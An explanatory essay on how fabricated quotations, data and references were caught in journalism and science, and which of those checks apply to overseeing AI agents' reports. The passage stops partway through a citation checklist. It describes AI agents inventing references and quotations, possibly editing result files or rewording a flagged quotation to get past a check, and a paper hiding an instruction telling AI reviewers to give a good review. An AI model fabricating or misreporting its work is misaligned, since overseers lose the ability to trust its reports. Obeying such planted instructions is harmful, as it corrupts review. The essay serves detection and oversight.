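# How fabrication is caught in journalism and science, and which methods carry over to AI agents

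## What fabrication is and what it takes to notice it

Fabrication is presenting invented statements, findings or actions as real. Reporters have invented interviews, scientists have invented measurements, and AI systems now write reports containing made-up quotations, references and results. Newsrooms, journals and universities have been catching human fabricators for decades, with help from editors, colleagues, rivals and sources who objected. Whether each of their methods works on an AI author depends on what it needed to work on a person.

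### Five things that can be wrong with a report

Suppose a city keeps its five branch libraries open until nine in the evening for eight weeks and asks for a short report on the trial. It receives this:

> Visits to the Northgate branch rose by 12.4 percent, and visits across the four branches with usable counts rose by 9 percent. "The reading room has never been so full," said Ruth Hallam, who manages Northgate. A library is one of the few warm places left in a city where nobody has to buy anything. The trial cost £41,300.

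The city, the branches and Hallam are imaginary. Every sentence of the library report has a different fault.

| Claim | What really happened | Name of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Northgate rose by 12.4 percent | The spreadsheet gives 12.4 percent for Southgate; Northgate rose by 3.1 | Misattribution |
| Four branches had usable counts | The fifth branch had good counts too, but visits there fell and the writer left it out | Falsification |
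| Hallam's remark | Nobody spoke to Hallam | Fabrication |
| The last warm room | The writer copied the sentence from a newspaper column and gave no credit | Plagiarism |
| The cost of £41,300 | The invoices come to £43,100; the writer swapped two digits | Honest error |

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which funds much of American biomedical research, defines fabrication in its *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". Falsification is manipulating materials or equipment, or changing or omitting data, so that the record misrepresents the research. Plagiarism is taking someone else's ideas, results or words without credit. HHS also drafted a definition of honest error but dropped it when commenters objected that it didn't clarify anything.

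Journalists define fabrication a little differently from scientists. The American Copy Editors Society's *Telling the Truth and Nothing But* (2013) describes it as "making up material and publishing it in the guise of truth", and under that heading also forbids altering a quotation to change its meaning or using the answer to one question as the reply to another. Scientists would probably call the altered quotation falsification. The society notes that plagiarism is in some ways the opposite of fabrication, because the plagiarist takes real material that somebody else produced. A plagiarised sentence may be true, so fact-checking will not expose it.

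HHS's definitions don't include misattribution. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) uses the category for papers written by AI, when a reported number exists in the author's files but belongs to a different experiment, measure or run. Anyone who searches the library spreadsheet for 12.4 will find it and may conclude that the reported figure is correct.

References go wrong in much the same ways. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* (Resnik and Hosseini, 2026) illustrates this with references to Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science. A reference that misspells Kuhn's first name and dates his best-known book to 1963 instead of 1962 gets small details of a real work wrong. One that cites the same book for a claim about research ethics that Kuhn never made in it misattributes the claim. One that cites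 Kuhn's *The Ethics of Science and Technology in the 20th Century* is fabricated, because no such book exists.

### Why intent matters for punishment and not for detection

HHS can find misconduct only if the evidence shows that the researcher more likely than not departed significantly from accepted practice, and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Honest error is exempt. Recklessness means "indifference to a known risk" of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. These standards are reasonable for people, who can lose a career over a finding.

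Resnik and Hosseini argue that researchers who use references supplied by a chatbot without checking them have recklessly fabricated data if the references serve as data, as they do in a review article. If a review reports that five papers out of a hundred mention a side effect, and those five do not exist, the finding has no basis. Resnik and Hosseini concede that institutions have rarely found misconduct on recklessness alone. Grove (2026), in *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*, quotes a milder view from the economist Jim Miller, who compares listing an AI-invented reference to driving slightly over the speed limit. Both sides accept that the reference is false but disagree about the penalty.

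A fact-checker can show that a claim is false without knowing what its author believed or intended. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* points out that a politician can sincerely believe a false statement. A fact-checker can still rate that statement false. The American Copy Editors Society would let an employer consider intent when deciding how to handle an offender, but it rejects "I didn't mean it" as a defence because the audience suffers either way.

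Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited biomedical papers, counting a reference as fabricated if no existing publication had the title it gave, according to the extract in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*. Retraction Watch reported that across nearly 2.5 million papers, the share with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The audit could not distinguish deliberate misconduct from careless use of AI or from the output of paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake papers. According to Practical Neurology, the team estimated how often its flags were right but not how many fabricated references it missed, so the true share could be higher.

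Intent matters to a checker only because it suggests where to look next. A writer who made up one quotation on purpose has quite possibly made up more, while two swapped digits in a cost figure are little reason to doubt the rest of the library report.

### The dispute over "hallucination"

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by predicting which words are likely to follow. People usually call their false output "hallucination", a term Emsley (2023) objects to in *ChatGPT*. Emsley, who edits a journal on schizophrenia, asked ChatGPT for studies of a particular brain region and received five references, three of which he could not trace. He argues that hallucinations are false perceptions, whereas the invented references were fabrication and the false summaries of real papers were falsification. He allows that "confabulation" would be better if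 one assumes no malice. According to *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, a confabulation in people is a false memory that fills a gap, and the person usually believes it.

A third position is that a language model produces text without regard to whether it is true, rather than misperceiving or lying. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, an essay in Scientific American, proposes calling this "bullshit". If a model produces true sentences in the same way as false ones, a page of correct statements is weak evidence that the next statement is correct.

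Some researchers complain that the word "hallucination" lumps together faults with different causes. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reserves "confabulation" for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily. For example, a model asked repeatedly which protein a certain drug targets sometimes gives the right variant and sometimes a wrong one. The paper separates these from errors learned from bad training data and from cases where a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" for nearly the reverse, an answer that stays wrong however one changes the prompt or the random settings, because the model lacks the knowledge. It uses "semantic illusion" for a wrong answer from a model that has the knowledge. The difference matters to anyone checking AI output, because asking the same question ten times exposes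 an answer that varies but not one that is wrong every time.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues call the fabrication label premature for other reasons. Most of the unsupported numbers they examined in AI-written papers were real numbers in the wrong place. Even a number that appears nowhere in the files may come from a calculation that the AI ran and did not save.

These are good reasons not to call every AI error a fabrication, but weaker reasons to avoid the word altogether, since it need not imply a motive. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a medical review, uses it for the creation of sources, data, documents or testimonies that do not exist, and states that this implies no human-like intent to deceive. In that sense, Hallam's remark is a fabrication whether a reporter or a language model wrote it, while the Northgate figure is not, because the number is real.

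### Agents, logs and LLM judges

An AI agent is a language model with software around it that lets it carry out tasks, whereas a chatbot mostly answers questions. The model writes a command, perhaps to search the web, open a file or run a program, and the software executes it and returns the result as text. This repeats until the model writes a report. In *Into the Unknown*, the set of test tasks that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied, agents write follow-ups to recent scientific papers. The median run took a little over an hour for the quickest agent and nearly twenty hours for the slowest.

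A run like this leaves result files, which hold the numbers that programs computed, and logs, which record each command and its output. It usually also leaves the agent's notes and drafts, but these deserve less trust. Alfaqeeh and colleagues do not count an agent's prose or code as evidence, because a number can appear in a draft without any experiment having produced it. An agent with permission to write files could also type a number into a result file. The most useful log is therefore one that the surrounding software keeps and the agent cannot edit.

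Hardly anyone has time to read all of this, so developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that receives the work and written criteria and returns a verdict with reasons. *Into the Unknown* used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as its judge. The model graded each of 135 submissions four times on yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the reported values trace back to recorded outputs. Only 21 submissions passed on integrity.

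Such verdicts need some caution. The order in which a judge sees competing texts can change its verdict, and a model can favour text it generated. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 re-grade 30 of the submissions with the same criteria but in different software, twice as many passed. A pass rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which judge produced it. A judge also reads whatever the author has put in the document. Retraction Watch describes a paper with an instruction to AI reviewers to give a good review, hidden in tiny type the same colour as the surrounding graph.

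### The four conditions of a detection channel

People are poor at recognising a lie from how it is told. *In their own words* (Junger, Koning and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of 206 studies in which unaided judges classified 54 percent of statements correctly, where guessing would give about 50, and spotted fewer than half of the lies. In ordinary life, people mostly discover lies later and by other means. When researchers asked people how they had discovered a lie, 32 percent of cases relied on information from a third party and 18 percent on physical evidence. People had caught only about 15 percent of the lies as they were told. *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection* also favours fact-checking over reading the speaker. Someone who studies only the wording of the library report has little chance of noticing that Hallam never spoke.

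So a fabrication comes to light by way of something outside the text. Call any route by which this happens a detection channel. It has four conditions:

1. There is a trace of the truth, such as a witness's memory, an invoice or a result file.
2. Some person or program is able to compare the claim with the trace.
3. That person has a reason to look, or somebody has set the program to run.
4. Someone receives the finding and acts on it.

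A channel that lacks any of these catches nothing. The trace tends to get the most attention, but it often goes unused because nobody has a reason to look. People take what they hear as true until they notice a discrepancy, and they generally refrain from accusing others of dishonesty, as *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* recounts. Retraction Watch reported that Jessica Waite, a hospital librarian in England, discovered invented references in a medical article because a colleague wanted two of them and could not find them. Other readers could have checked the same journal issues but had no reason to.

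The people who receive a complaint can fail too. An education journal published an editorial with nonexistent references. Its editors would normally handle a complaint, but they had written the editorial, so the publisher, Taylor & Francis, had to step in and retract it.

When the author is an AI agent, each condition may stay the same, grow stronger or disappear. Suppose first that a freelance writer made up Hallam's remark. Her memory of giving no interview is the trace, and she can compare it with the printed words in seconds. She has reason to look because the quotation carries her name and her employer will read it. The official who commissioned the report can withdraw it and stop hiring the writer.

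Now suppose an agent wrote it. Hallam's memory is as good as before, and a complete log adds a stronger trace, because nobody can point to a source for words that appear in nothing the agent opened or received. Comparison is easier too, since a program can search the log for the sentence with little effort. But a reason to look is less likely to arise. Hallam has one only if she sees the report, and an agent may turn out hundreds of reports that one official skims and files. No colleague will wonder when the writer found time for an interview. The city can make up for this with a rule that a program checks every quotation before release, but somebody has to adopt the rule and somebody has to read the warnings. If the warnings go only to the agent, it may reword the quotation and carry on.

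The problems in the other sentences have to be caught in other ways. A search for 12.4 finds a match, so catching the Northgate error takes a checker who reads the row label as well as the number. The omitted branch is harder to catch because nothing in the text points to its figures. Someone has to open the raw counts and ask why the report uses four branches and not five. The columnist is the person most likely to recognise the copied sentence, if the report reaches a reader of the column. The city's finance office should discover the wrong cost, whoever or whatever wrote the report, because it has to pay the invoices.

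## Who caught the known fabricators

In 2011 the Dutch social psychologist Diederik Stapel turned out to have invented data for years. Three others in the field asked why nobody had noticed sooner. They had assumed that reviewers would spot invented findings before publication, or that other scientists would fail to reproduce them afterwards. They collected earlier fraud cases to see whether either had happened.

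### Forty frauds in science

In *What Can We Do to Reduce Scientific Misconduct?*, Stroebe, Postmes and Spears (2012) explain that official case reports typically omit how the fraud was discovered. They had to rely on newspapers, which limited them to 40 of the more spectacular cases, a convenience sample rather than a random one.

Hardly any of the 40 came to light through peer review or a failed replication, in which another team repeats a study and gets a different result. By far the most common route was a report from a whistleblower. Most whistleblowers were collaborators, often PhD students or postdoctoral researchers, who knew how the laboratory worked. Audits, in which investigators demand a study's materials and reanalyse its data, also identified a fair number of frauds. But institutions mostly order an audit after they suspect someone, so it tends to provide proof of fraud rather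 than raise the first suspicion. Statistics played a part in two cases from around the time of the study, when Uri Simonsohn found problems in papers by the social psychologists Dirk Smeesters and Lawrence Sanna. Both resigned. *Scientific Misconduct and the Myth of Self-Correction in Science* (2012), the trio's longer article, found no evidence that psychology was more vulnerable to fraud than biomedicine.

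Peer review misses fabrication largely because reviewers rely on what the author tells them when they judge whether a hypothesis follows from the theory and whether something else could explain the result. That doesn't excuse every miss, since several of the fraudsters were sloppy enough that a reviewer might have become suspicious.

Stroebe and colleagues give several reasons to doubt replication as a way to detect fraud, though it has more defenders. Journals seldom publish replications, so researchers seldom do them. True results can also fail to replicate. Other psychologists could only occasionally reproduce a 1959 experiment by Festinger and Carlsmith, until someone worked out that participants had to feel free to choose and that their choice had to have bad consequences. A successful replication doesn't show that the original data were real, because fabricators usually pick plausible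 hypotheses, which may well be true. Other researchers have replicated some findings from Stapel's doctoral work that an investigating committee suspected were fraudulent.

The trio conclude that science's ability to correct itself is an illusion. Their cases support a narrower claim, that review and replication rarely exposed the famous frauds. A field can drop a false finding without learning that somebody invented it, and such a case would never reach a newspaper. Replication also helped expose the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön, because repeated failures to reproduce his results led colleagues to look closely at his papers.

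The students and postdocs had an advantage that reviewers lacked, because they were around when the data should have been coming in.

### Frauds in companies

Studies of company fraud have larger samples. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly asks its members about cases they have investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases. Tips exposed 43 percent, internal audits 15 percent and reviews by management 13 percent. Employees supplied 55 percent of the tips, so employee tips exposed roughly a quarter of all cases. Customers and vendors supplied most of the other tips.

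These figures are only loosely comparable with the science cases. Nine in ten of ACFE's cases involved people stealing or misusing their employer's assets, and only 6 percent involved false financial statements, the category most similar to a fabricated result. Missing money also tends to leave someone with a loss, which an invented measurement may not do.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied something closer to fabrication: 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, identified from shareholder lawsuits. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who had set the exposure in motion. In 152 cases it was someone other than the company's own management or board:

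| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17 percent |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5 percent |
| News media | 13 percent |
| Industry regulators | 13 percent |
| Auditors | 10.5 percent |
| Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator | 7 percent |

No group dominates, and the two groups with an official duty to watch company accounts, the auditors and the commission, together made less than a fifth of the discoveries. Employees may have made more of them than the table shows, because a journalist or short seller credited with a discovery may have had a secret tip from inside the company.

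Employees come across relevant information in their ordinary work, while outsiders have to look for it. Whether employees come forward depends partly on what they stand to gain or lose, including how their organisation treats people who report. In American health care, where someone who reports fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds. In other industries they exposed 14 percent. Of the employees who gave their names, 82 percent said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result.

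### Janet Cooke and "Jimmy's World"

On 28 September 1980, *The Washington Post* ran a front-page story about Jimmy, an eight-year-old heroin addict who did not exist. Its author, Janet Cooke, had joined the paper in January. The best account of how the paper came to publish the story is by its ombudsman, the person it employed to examine its own conduct.

According to Green (1981) in *The Players*, Cooke described herself in her job application as a Phi Beta Kappa graduate of Vassar, a prestigious college. Ben Bradlee, the executive editor, underlined the claim. The paper then gave her references only a cursory check.

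That summer an editor asked Cooke to look into a rumoured new kind of heroin. She didn't find it, but she returned with 145 pages of handwritten notes and two hours of taped interviews with social workers and drug experts. While describing this material to Milton Coleman, the city editor, she mentioned an eight-year-old addict. Coleman told her that this was the story and it belonged on the front page. About two weeks later she reported that she couldn't find the boy. A week after that, she said she had found another boy.

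Coleman had promised Cooke that she could keep her sources confidential, and he didn't ask for the mother's name or the address. Cooke also said that the mother's boyfriend had threatened her with a knife, so the secrecy seemed to be for her safety.

The story went through several checks, none of which could have revealed that Jimmy was invented. Coleman asked someone knowledgeable whether Cooke had described a heroin injection correctly. The description was accurate, which made the scene plausible but didn't make it any more likely that Cooke had witnessed it. The paper's lawyer suggested changing the boyfriend's home town from Atlanta to "the South" and cutting a reference to public housing, because either detail might help someone identify the family. Both changes also made the story harder to check. Bob Woodward, who ran local news, had a separate category for stories that might bring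 a libel suit or criminal charges, but this one wasn't in it because everyone in the story was anonymous.

Each editor also relied on the others. Coleman had seen the name Tyrone in an early draft and heard which school the boy attended. Through newsroom gossip, colleagues came to believe that Coleman knew who the child was. Coleman trusted the editors above him to catch anything he missed. "We never really debated whether or not it was true," he told Green.

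Publication prompted a citywide police search for the boy, a check on the story that no newsroom would have arranged. Schools and social services helped, and the police were prepared to pay up to $10,000 for information. The mayor wrongly announced that the city already knew Jimmy and that he was receiving treatment. Within a week Coleman was uneasy, because he thought the police should have found the boy in three days. Courtland Milloy, a reporter the paper had paired with Cooke to look for another child addict, was also worried.

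Time's *A Fraud in the Pulitzers* reports that other colleagues had doubts, and that black reporters in particular found Cooke's picture of life in the ghetto unconvincing. Meyer recalls in *Recalling “Jimmy’s World” at the Washington Post* that Milloy gave a warning. The Post still nominated the story for a Pulitzer Prize, which it won on 13 April 1981.

The prize made people read Cooke's biography. Her former employer, the *Toledo Blade*, prepared a proud article about her. CJR's *The fabulist who changed journalism* recounts that the *Blade*'s editors then read her biographical sketch and found that it didn't match what they knew of her. On Tuesday afternoon Vassar telephoned Bradlee to say that Cooke hadn't graduated there, and the Associated Press told the managing editor that she had no master's degree from the University of Toledo either. Cooke admitted exaggerating her education but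 stood by her story about Jimmy. Her editors kept questioning her and went with her to look for his house, which they couldn't find. Time reported that nearly eleven hours after her first admission, she confessed that she had made him up. She resigned and the paper returned the prize.

Colleagues who knew the city had rightly doubted Cooke's story for months, but they couldn't prove it was false, because a failed search for Jimmy could mean that a frightened family was hiding. Cooke's degrees had nothing to do with Jimmy, but two universities held records of them, and those records gave the *Post*'s editors grounds to demand proof of everything else. This suggests that checks of an AI agent's report should also start with the claims that are easiest to verify. If one of them fails, a more laborious search of the rest is easier to justify. But a wrong reference may be weaker evidence against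 an agent's other claims than a false degree was against Cooke's.

### The first doubt and the proof

In other famous cases, too, someone became suspicious before anyone could show what had happened. The table includes a few cases of falsification, and several of the accused never admitted inventing anything.

| Case | Who first doubted | What settled it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janet Cooke, *The Washington Post* | Colleagues who knew the city | False degrees, a failed search for the house, confession | Six and a half months from publication |
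| Stephen Glass, *The New Republic* | People he wrote about, then a rival reporter who couldn't find a company in his story | His editor's visit to the site of an invented conference | More than two years of invented stories |
| Jayson Blair, *The New York Times* | Editors worried by his errors, then a reporter whose work he had copied | The paper's review of his travel and phone records | At least six months of false reports |
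| Claas Relotius, *Der Spiegel* | A reporter who shared a byline with him | Filmed interviews with people in the story, confession | Several years |
| Jan Hendrik Schön, physics | Physicists who couldn't reproduce his results | The same curves in papers on different devices | About four years |
| Diederik Stapel, psychology | Junior researchers in his department | University inquiry, confession | At least seven years |
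| Marc Hauser, animal cognition | Members of his laboratory | University and federal inquiries into the laboratory's records | About eight years from the earliest paper at issue |
| Yoshitaka Fujii, anaesthesia | Anaesthetists who found his published data too neat | Statistical analysis of his trials, then a formal inquiry | Twelve years from the first published doubt |
| Dirk Smeesters, psychology | An outside researcher using statistics | University inquiry, which found probable data selection | Under a year from the first doubt |
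| Michael LaCour, political science | Researchers trying to run a similar study | The survey firm knew nothing of the project | Five months from publication |
| Francesca Gino, behavioural science | A doctoral student at another university | Harvard's comparison of data files; Gino denies misconduct | About eleven years from the earliest disputed paper |
| Aidan Toner-Rogers, economics | A computer scientist who questioned his paper | Confidential MIT review, after which MIT disowned the data | About six months from release |

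The people in the second column mostly had knowledge that the fabricator hadn't planned for. They knew the neighbourhood, had tried the experiment or had written the original article. Few could have proved anything alone. Proof usually took someone, often the employer, with the authority to demand files and travel records or to question the author.

An AI agent's overseer usually has the authority to open the agent's files from the start, so proof of fabrication should come faster than it did for Fujii, whose critics had only his published papers. But the overseer may lack a steady supply of people with a reason to doubt the agent's work.

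### The fabricators nobody caught

All of these counts cover only people who were caught, so they don't show whether insiders are the best detectors of fabrication. A channel can lead the count simply because it has had more opportunities. In a hypothetical case, 500 fabricators work alongside colleagues who could notice, and the colleagues expose 20 of them. Someone also runs a statistical test on the papers of ten other fabricators and exposes five. Insiders lead the count by four to one, but they caught only 4 percent of the fabricators they might have caught, while the test caught half.

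The number of fabricators each method caught depends on how often people used it as well as how well it works, and people rarely ran statistical tests or opened the raw data. An overseer of AI agents can decide how often to run each check, so a method that caught few human fabricators may still be worth running on every report.

Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that the lawsuits they studied also leave out frauds that a company stopped so early that the public never heard of them. Similarly, a list of journalism scandals would leave out invented stories that editors quietly rejected, so those editors would get no credit for catching them.

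The scandal at the energy company Enron gives some idea of how much corporate fraud stays hidden. After it broke in late 2001, suspicion spread to every client of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, which audited about a fifth of large American public companies. New auditors, journalists and short sellers all looked for trouble at those companies. Before the scandal, Andersen's clients had seemed no more prone to fraud than other companies.

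The share of companies with a known fraud equals the share committing fraud multiplied by the chance of being caught. If fraud is equally common among ordinary companies and Andersen's former clients, who faced closer scrutiny, then dividing the first group's rate of known fraud by the second's gives the ratio of their chances of being caught. For example, if 1 percent of ordinary companies have a known fraud, against 3 percent of the former clients, a fraudulent company's chance of being caught under ordinary scrutiny is at most one in three, and lower if the closer scrutiny also missed some fraud. The best estimate from the real figures is about one in three, with a range of 24 to 45 percent, so most corporate fraud probably went undetected.

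Science has had no such accident, so researchers have asked scientists directly about fraud. Stroebe and colleagues wrote that most estimates put research fraud at around 1 to 2 percent. Fanelli (2009), in *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?*, pooled earlier surveys and found that about 2 percent of scientists admitted having fabricated, falsified or modified data or results at least once. About 14 percent said they knew of a colleague who had falsified data, but several may have meant the same colleague.

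Some scientists who have faked data presumably deny it even in an anonymous survey. To encourage honesty, John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*, told some of the psychologists they surveyed that a donation to charity would depend on how truthful their answers appeared, as judged by a scoring method. In that group, 1.7 percent admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6 percent of those without this incentive. The gap suggests that surveys without such an incentive undercount falsification, though both figures rest on a small number of confessions.

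A large Dutch survey by Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2022) used randomised response, a technique that hides what any one person admits. In a common version, a sixth of respondents are randomly told to answer yes and another sixth to answer no, whatever the truth, and the rest answer honestly. Nobody can tell a forced yes from a real one, but the researchers can subtract the expected number of forced ones. The Dutch team estimated that 4.3 percent of researchers had fabricated data in the previous three years and 4.2 percent had falsified it.

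Those figures are higher than most, perhaps because people felt safer, but the method is also sensitive to careless answers. In the version just described, a population with no fabricators would produce 16.7 percent yes answers, and one with 4 percent fabricators would produce 19.3 percent. A few people in every hundred could create that whole difference by misreading the instructions and wrongly answering yes. Also, only about a fifth of the invited researchers took part, and the others may have declined because they had more to hide or because they had less time.

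So the true rate could be 1 percent or several times that. Even the low figure implies far more fabricators than have ever been publicly named. The surveys cover what people did, not how they avoided getting caught, so we can't tell whether their colleagues noticed nothing or noticed and kept quiet.

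## Checking sources and quotations before release

Most known fabricators were caught only after their inventions had been published. Many American magazines try to catch errors earlier by giving each story to a fact-checker who had no part in writing it. Daily newspapers mostly don't, because a reporter may hand in a story only a few hours before the paper goes on sale, as the journalist Brendan Koerner explained in a 2003 interview with the radio programme On the Media. An AI agent's report can usually wait a few hours, so its overseer has time to use the magazines' method.

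### What a magazine fact-checker does

Cross (2025), in *We need fact-checkers more than ever. Here’s how to work with one*, describes checking facts as a student intern at a fitness magazine. Every fact and quotation in a story had a number that identified its source, either a document or a person to phone. Cross called these people and read out the facts one at a time, starting with the spelling of their names, and drew a pencil line through each one they confirmed. Checking one fact at a time is slow, but a sentence can contain four or five claims, and someone who hears the whole sentence may agree without noticing that one is wrong.

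Rolzhausen (2023) describes how fact-checkers work at *The Atlantic* in *Word by Word, Line by Line*. The checker first goes through the piece with its author to learn where each fact came from, and asks what the author is most worried about. The checker then underlines every fact in red, contacts the author's sources, consults a few experts and takes any problems back to the author with suggested wording. Checking takes a few hours for a short article and can take months for a legally risky one.

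One of Rolzhausen's examples is a 2015 article on the Islamic State by Graeme Wood. A draft attributed a claim about the group's leaders to friends of Musa Cerantonio, an Australian supporter. When Rolzhausen asked Cerantonio about it, he said the person was someone he talked to in chat rooms, not a friend. Wood realised who he meant, and the magazine changed the attribution. Cerantonio also softened another statement he had made to Wood, and two other people quoted in the article thought its wording too strong. A checker who only compared the draft with Wood's interviews might have missed both problems.

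The writer supplies most of what the fact-checker works with. Cross advises writers to hand over a list of sources with contact details, recordings and transcripts of interviews, copies of every document, and any calculations. A writer who puts a character in a blue dress should send a photograph of the dress. This material makes honest mistakes easy to find. It is much less useful for catching invention, because a checker who relies on it alone can establish only that the story agrees with what the writer supplied.

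Going outside the package doesn't help much if the checker relies on an unchecked source. According to *The Believer*, Michael Kinsley, a former editor of *The New Republic*, complained that magazine checkers accepted a fact if *The New York Times* had printed it, although the *Times* had no fact-checkers.

### How Stephen Glass satisfied his checkers

Stephen Glass joined *The New Republic*, a political magazine in Washington, in 1995. He was an assistant editor for a while. According to Robertson's *Shattered Glass at The New Republic* (1998), that job in effect made him a fact-checker, so he knew what checkers would ask for.

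Years later Glass applied to become a lawyer, and the Supreme Court of California described his fabrications in *In re Glass* (2014). In June 1996 he published an invented quotation in which an unnamed source mocked a congressman. He went on to invent people and events, and eventually testified that all but a handful of his 42 articles for the magazine contained fabrications.

Glass forged interview notes for the checkers. One checker, Joseph Landau, testified that Glass had a superior reputation for accuracy because his notes were so thorough. When a fact lacked support, Glass promised to phone the source and soon returned with confirmation and new details, which reassured Landau that the checking was working. But Glass learned from each question what evidence he still had to invent. He also tended to leave the checking until the last minute, so it was rushed and nobody could do it face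 to face.

Glass had ways to keep checkers from calling his sources themselves. Koerner told On the Media that Glass used to say an unnamed source would panic if a checker called, and the checkers accepted this. Charles Lane, his last editor at the magazine, told The Independent that Glass disguised his voice and left voicemails posing as his sources.

Glass's article "Hack Heaven", in the issue dated 18 May 1998, described a 15-year-old who broke into the computers of a big software company, Jukt Micronics, and got a job there. It also mentioned a hackers' conference in Bethesda, Maryland, and a radio campaign in Nevada that urged companies not to hire hackers. Lane told reporters at the time that handwritten notes had satisfied the checkers, according to Deseret News. Jason Zengerle, who checked the article, told Poynter (2024) that he wished he had pressed Glass instead of taking his word.

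Adam Penenberg covered technology for Forbes Digital Tool, the website of the business magazine *Forbes*. Robertson recounts that Penenberg assumed the story was true and that he had missed it. He wanted to write a follow-up, but none of the hackers he trusted had heard of the events it described, and a web search for Jukt Micronics found nothing. He asked a software trade association, California's tax board and the California secretary of state's office about the company, and looked for a phone listing in all 15 of the state's area codes. *Forbes* also called police forces, newspapers and radio stations in Nevada to ask about the radio campaign. Nobody could find any trace of the company or the campaign.

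Penenberg (1998), in *lies, damned lies, and fiction*, complained that it is hard to prove that something does not exist. This was easier to prove for a company than for Jimmy, the child in Janet Cooke's story. A large Californian company has to register and pay tax, so its absence from registration and tax records is strong evidence that it does not exist.

When Penenberg took his questions to Lane, Lane had Glass show him the building in Bethesda where the conference had supposedly taken place. Someone who worked there said there had been no conference. As Lane pressed him, Glass spent a night forging more notes, along with business cards, newsletters, a voicemail box and a website for Jukt Micronics. He also persuaded his brother to pose as a source. On Saturday 9 May, Lane confronted him about the brother. Glass admitted he had made the story up, and Lane fired him. Lane hadn't known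 of any questions about the article until *Forbes* called, according to *Forbes smokes out fake New Republic story on hackers* (Penenberg, 1998).

Penenberg succeeded because he used records that Glass had no part in making. His search was ordinary fact-checking, and anyone at *The New Republic* could have phoned the same offices. Lane told Robertson that "fact-checking is not a defense against a systematic deception of this kind", which is true of checking a story against its author's notes. *Der Spiegel*'s fact-checkers also failed to stop Claas Relotius for years.

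Zengerle gave Poynter another reason nobody at the magazine did this. To catch Glass, a checker with only 10 or 15 colleagues would have had to accuse one of them of fraud. An AI agent's overseer can have a program look up every company and reference without offending anyone.

The overseer should treat the agent's notes much as the checkers should have treated Glass's, even if the agent has no motive to deceive. If a language model makes up a quotation while summarising an article, the same quotation may appear in both its notes and its report, and a checker who compares them won't detect the fabrication.

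### The people *Rolling Stone* didn't call

On 19 November 2014, *Rolling Stone* published "A Rape on Campus" by Sabrina Rubin Erdely. In it, a University of Virginia student, whom the magazine called Jackie, said that seven men had raped her at a fraternity house two years earlier. The magazine effectively retracted her account on 5 December, and the police later found no substantive basis for it. Erdely had relied on what Jackie told her, and Columbia Journalism Review's *Rolling Stone’s investigation* found no evidence that Erdely had invented anything.

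The fact-checker spent more than four hours on the phone with Jackie, who corrected details as they went, and came away with no doubts. Böhmke argues in *When Sources Lie* that lawyers know not to treat a consistent account as a true one. A witness who contradicts herself becomes less credible, but one who repeats the same account may still be lying. The call could show that the article matched Jackie's account, but not that her account was true. Asking an AI agent whether its own quotation is correct has the same weakness.

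Jackie said that three friends had met her soon after the attack and that two of them had discouraged her from reporting it. The article called the third Randall. Jackie told Erdely that he had refused, rather crudely, to be interviewed, and the magazine printed the refusal without making clear that Jackie was its source. Neither Erdely nor the checker had spoken to Randall. The checker noticed, wrote "Any way we can confirm with him?" on a draft and raised it with Erdely and her editor, who decided to leave the passage as it was. The checker didn't take it to the head of her department.

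Randall, whose real name is Ryan Duffin, told the inquiry that he and Jackie never had that conversation. If he is right, the magazine published a fabricated quotation even though its reporter accurately wrote down what she heard. All three friends said they would have talked to Erdely if she had contacted them.

Erdely contacted the fraternity but asked only whether it could comment on allegations of gang rape. She didn't give the date or mention that the man accused of organising the attack was supposedly a member who worked as a lifeguard. After publication, the fraternity went through its bank records and social media and reported that it had held no party that night. It also compared its membership with the pool's staff and found that no member was a lifeguard there. The checker could have given the fraternity these details before publication, but she relied on Erdely's exchange with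 it.

She also wrongly believed that the university had accepted Jackie's story. The university had heard it from Jackie too. An AI agent can create the same false impression of independent confirmation by citing five web pages that all repeat one press release. Checking that all five pages exist would not reveal that they share a source.

### Four questions about every citation

Peer reviewers rarely find invented data, because they rely on what a paper's authors tell them. They also miss inventions that anyone could find with a search engine. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, searched for invented references in papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, by Esau, Shmatko and colleagues, reports invented references in 50 papers. Three to five reviewers had already read each paper,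 and most of these reviewers had missed them.

Researchers don't always check the references they cite. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5 percent said they copied and pasted formatted references without checking them.

An overseer can require every citation in an AI-written report to pass a fixed set of checks. Suppose the agent that wrote the library report adds that Okafor and Lind (2021), in the *Northern Library Review*, found that evening opening "brings in people who had never held a card". The authors, the journal and the quotation are imaginary. The checker would ask:

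1. **Does the source exist?** The checker searches for the title in several databases instead of trusting the agent's link. If nothing turns up, a person should look further, because old books and council memos are often not online.
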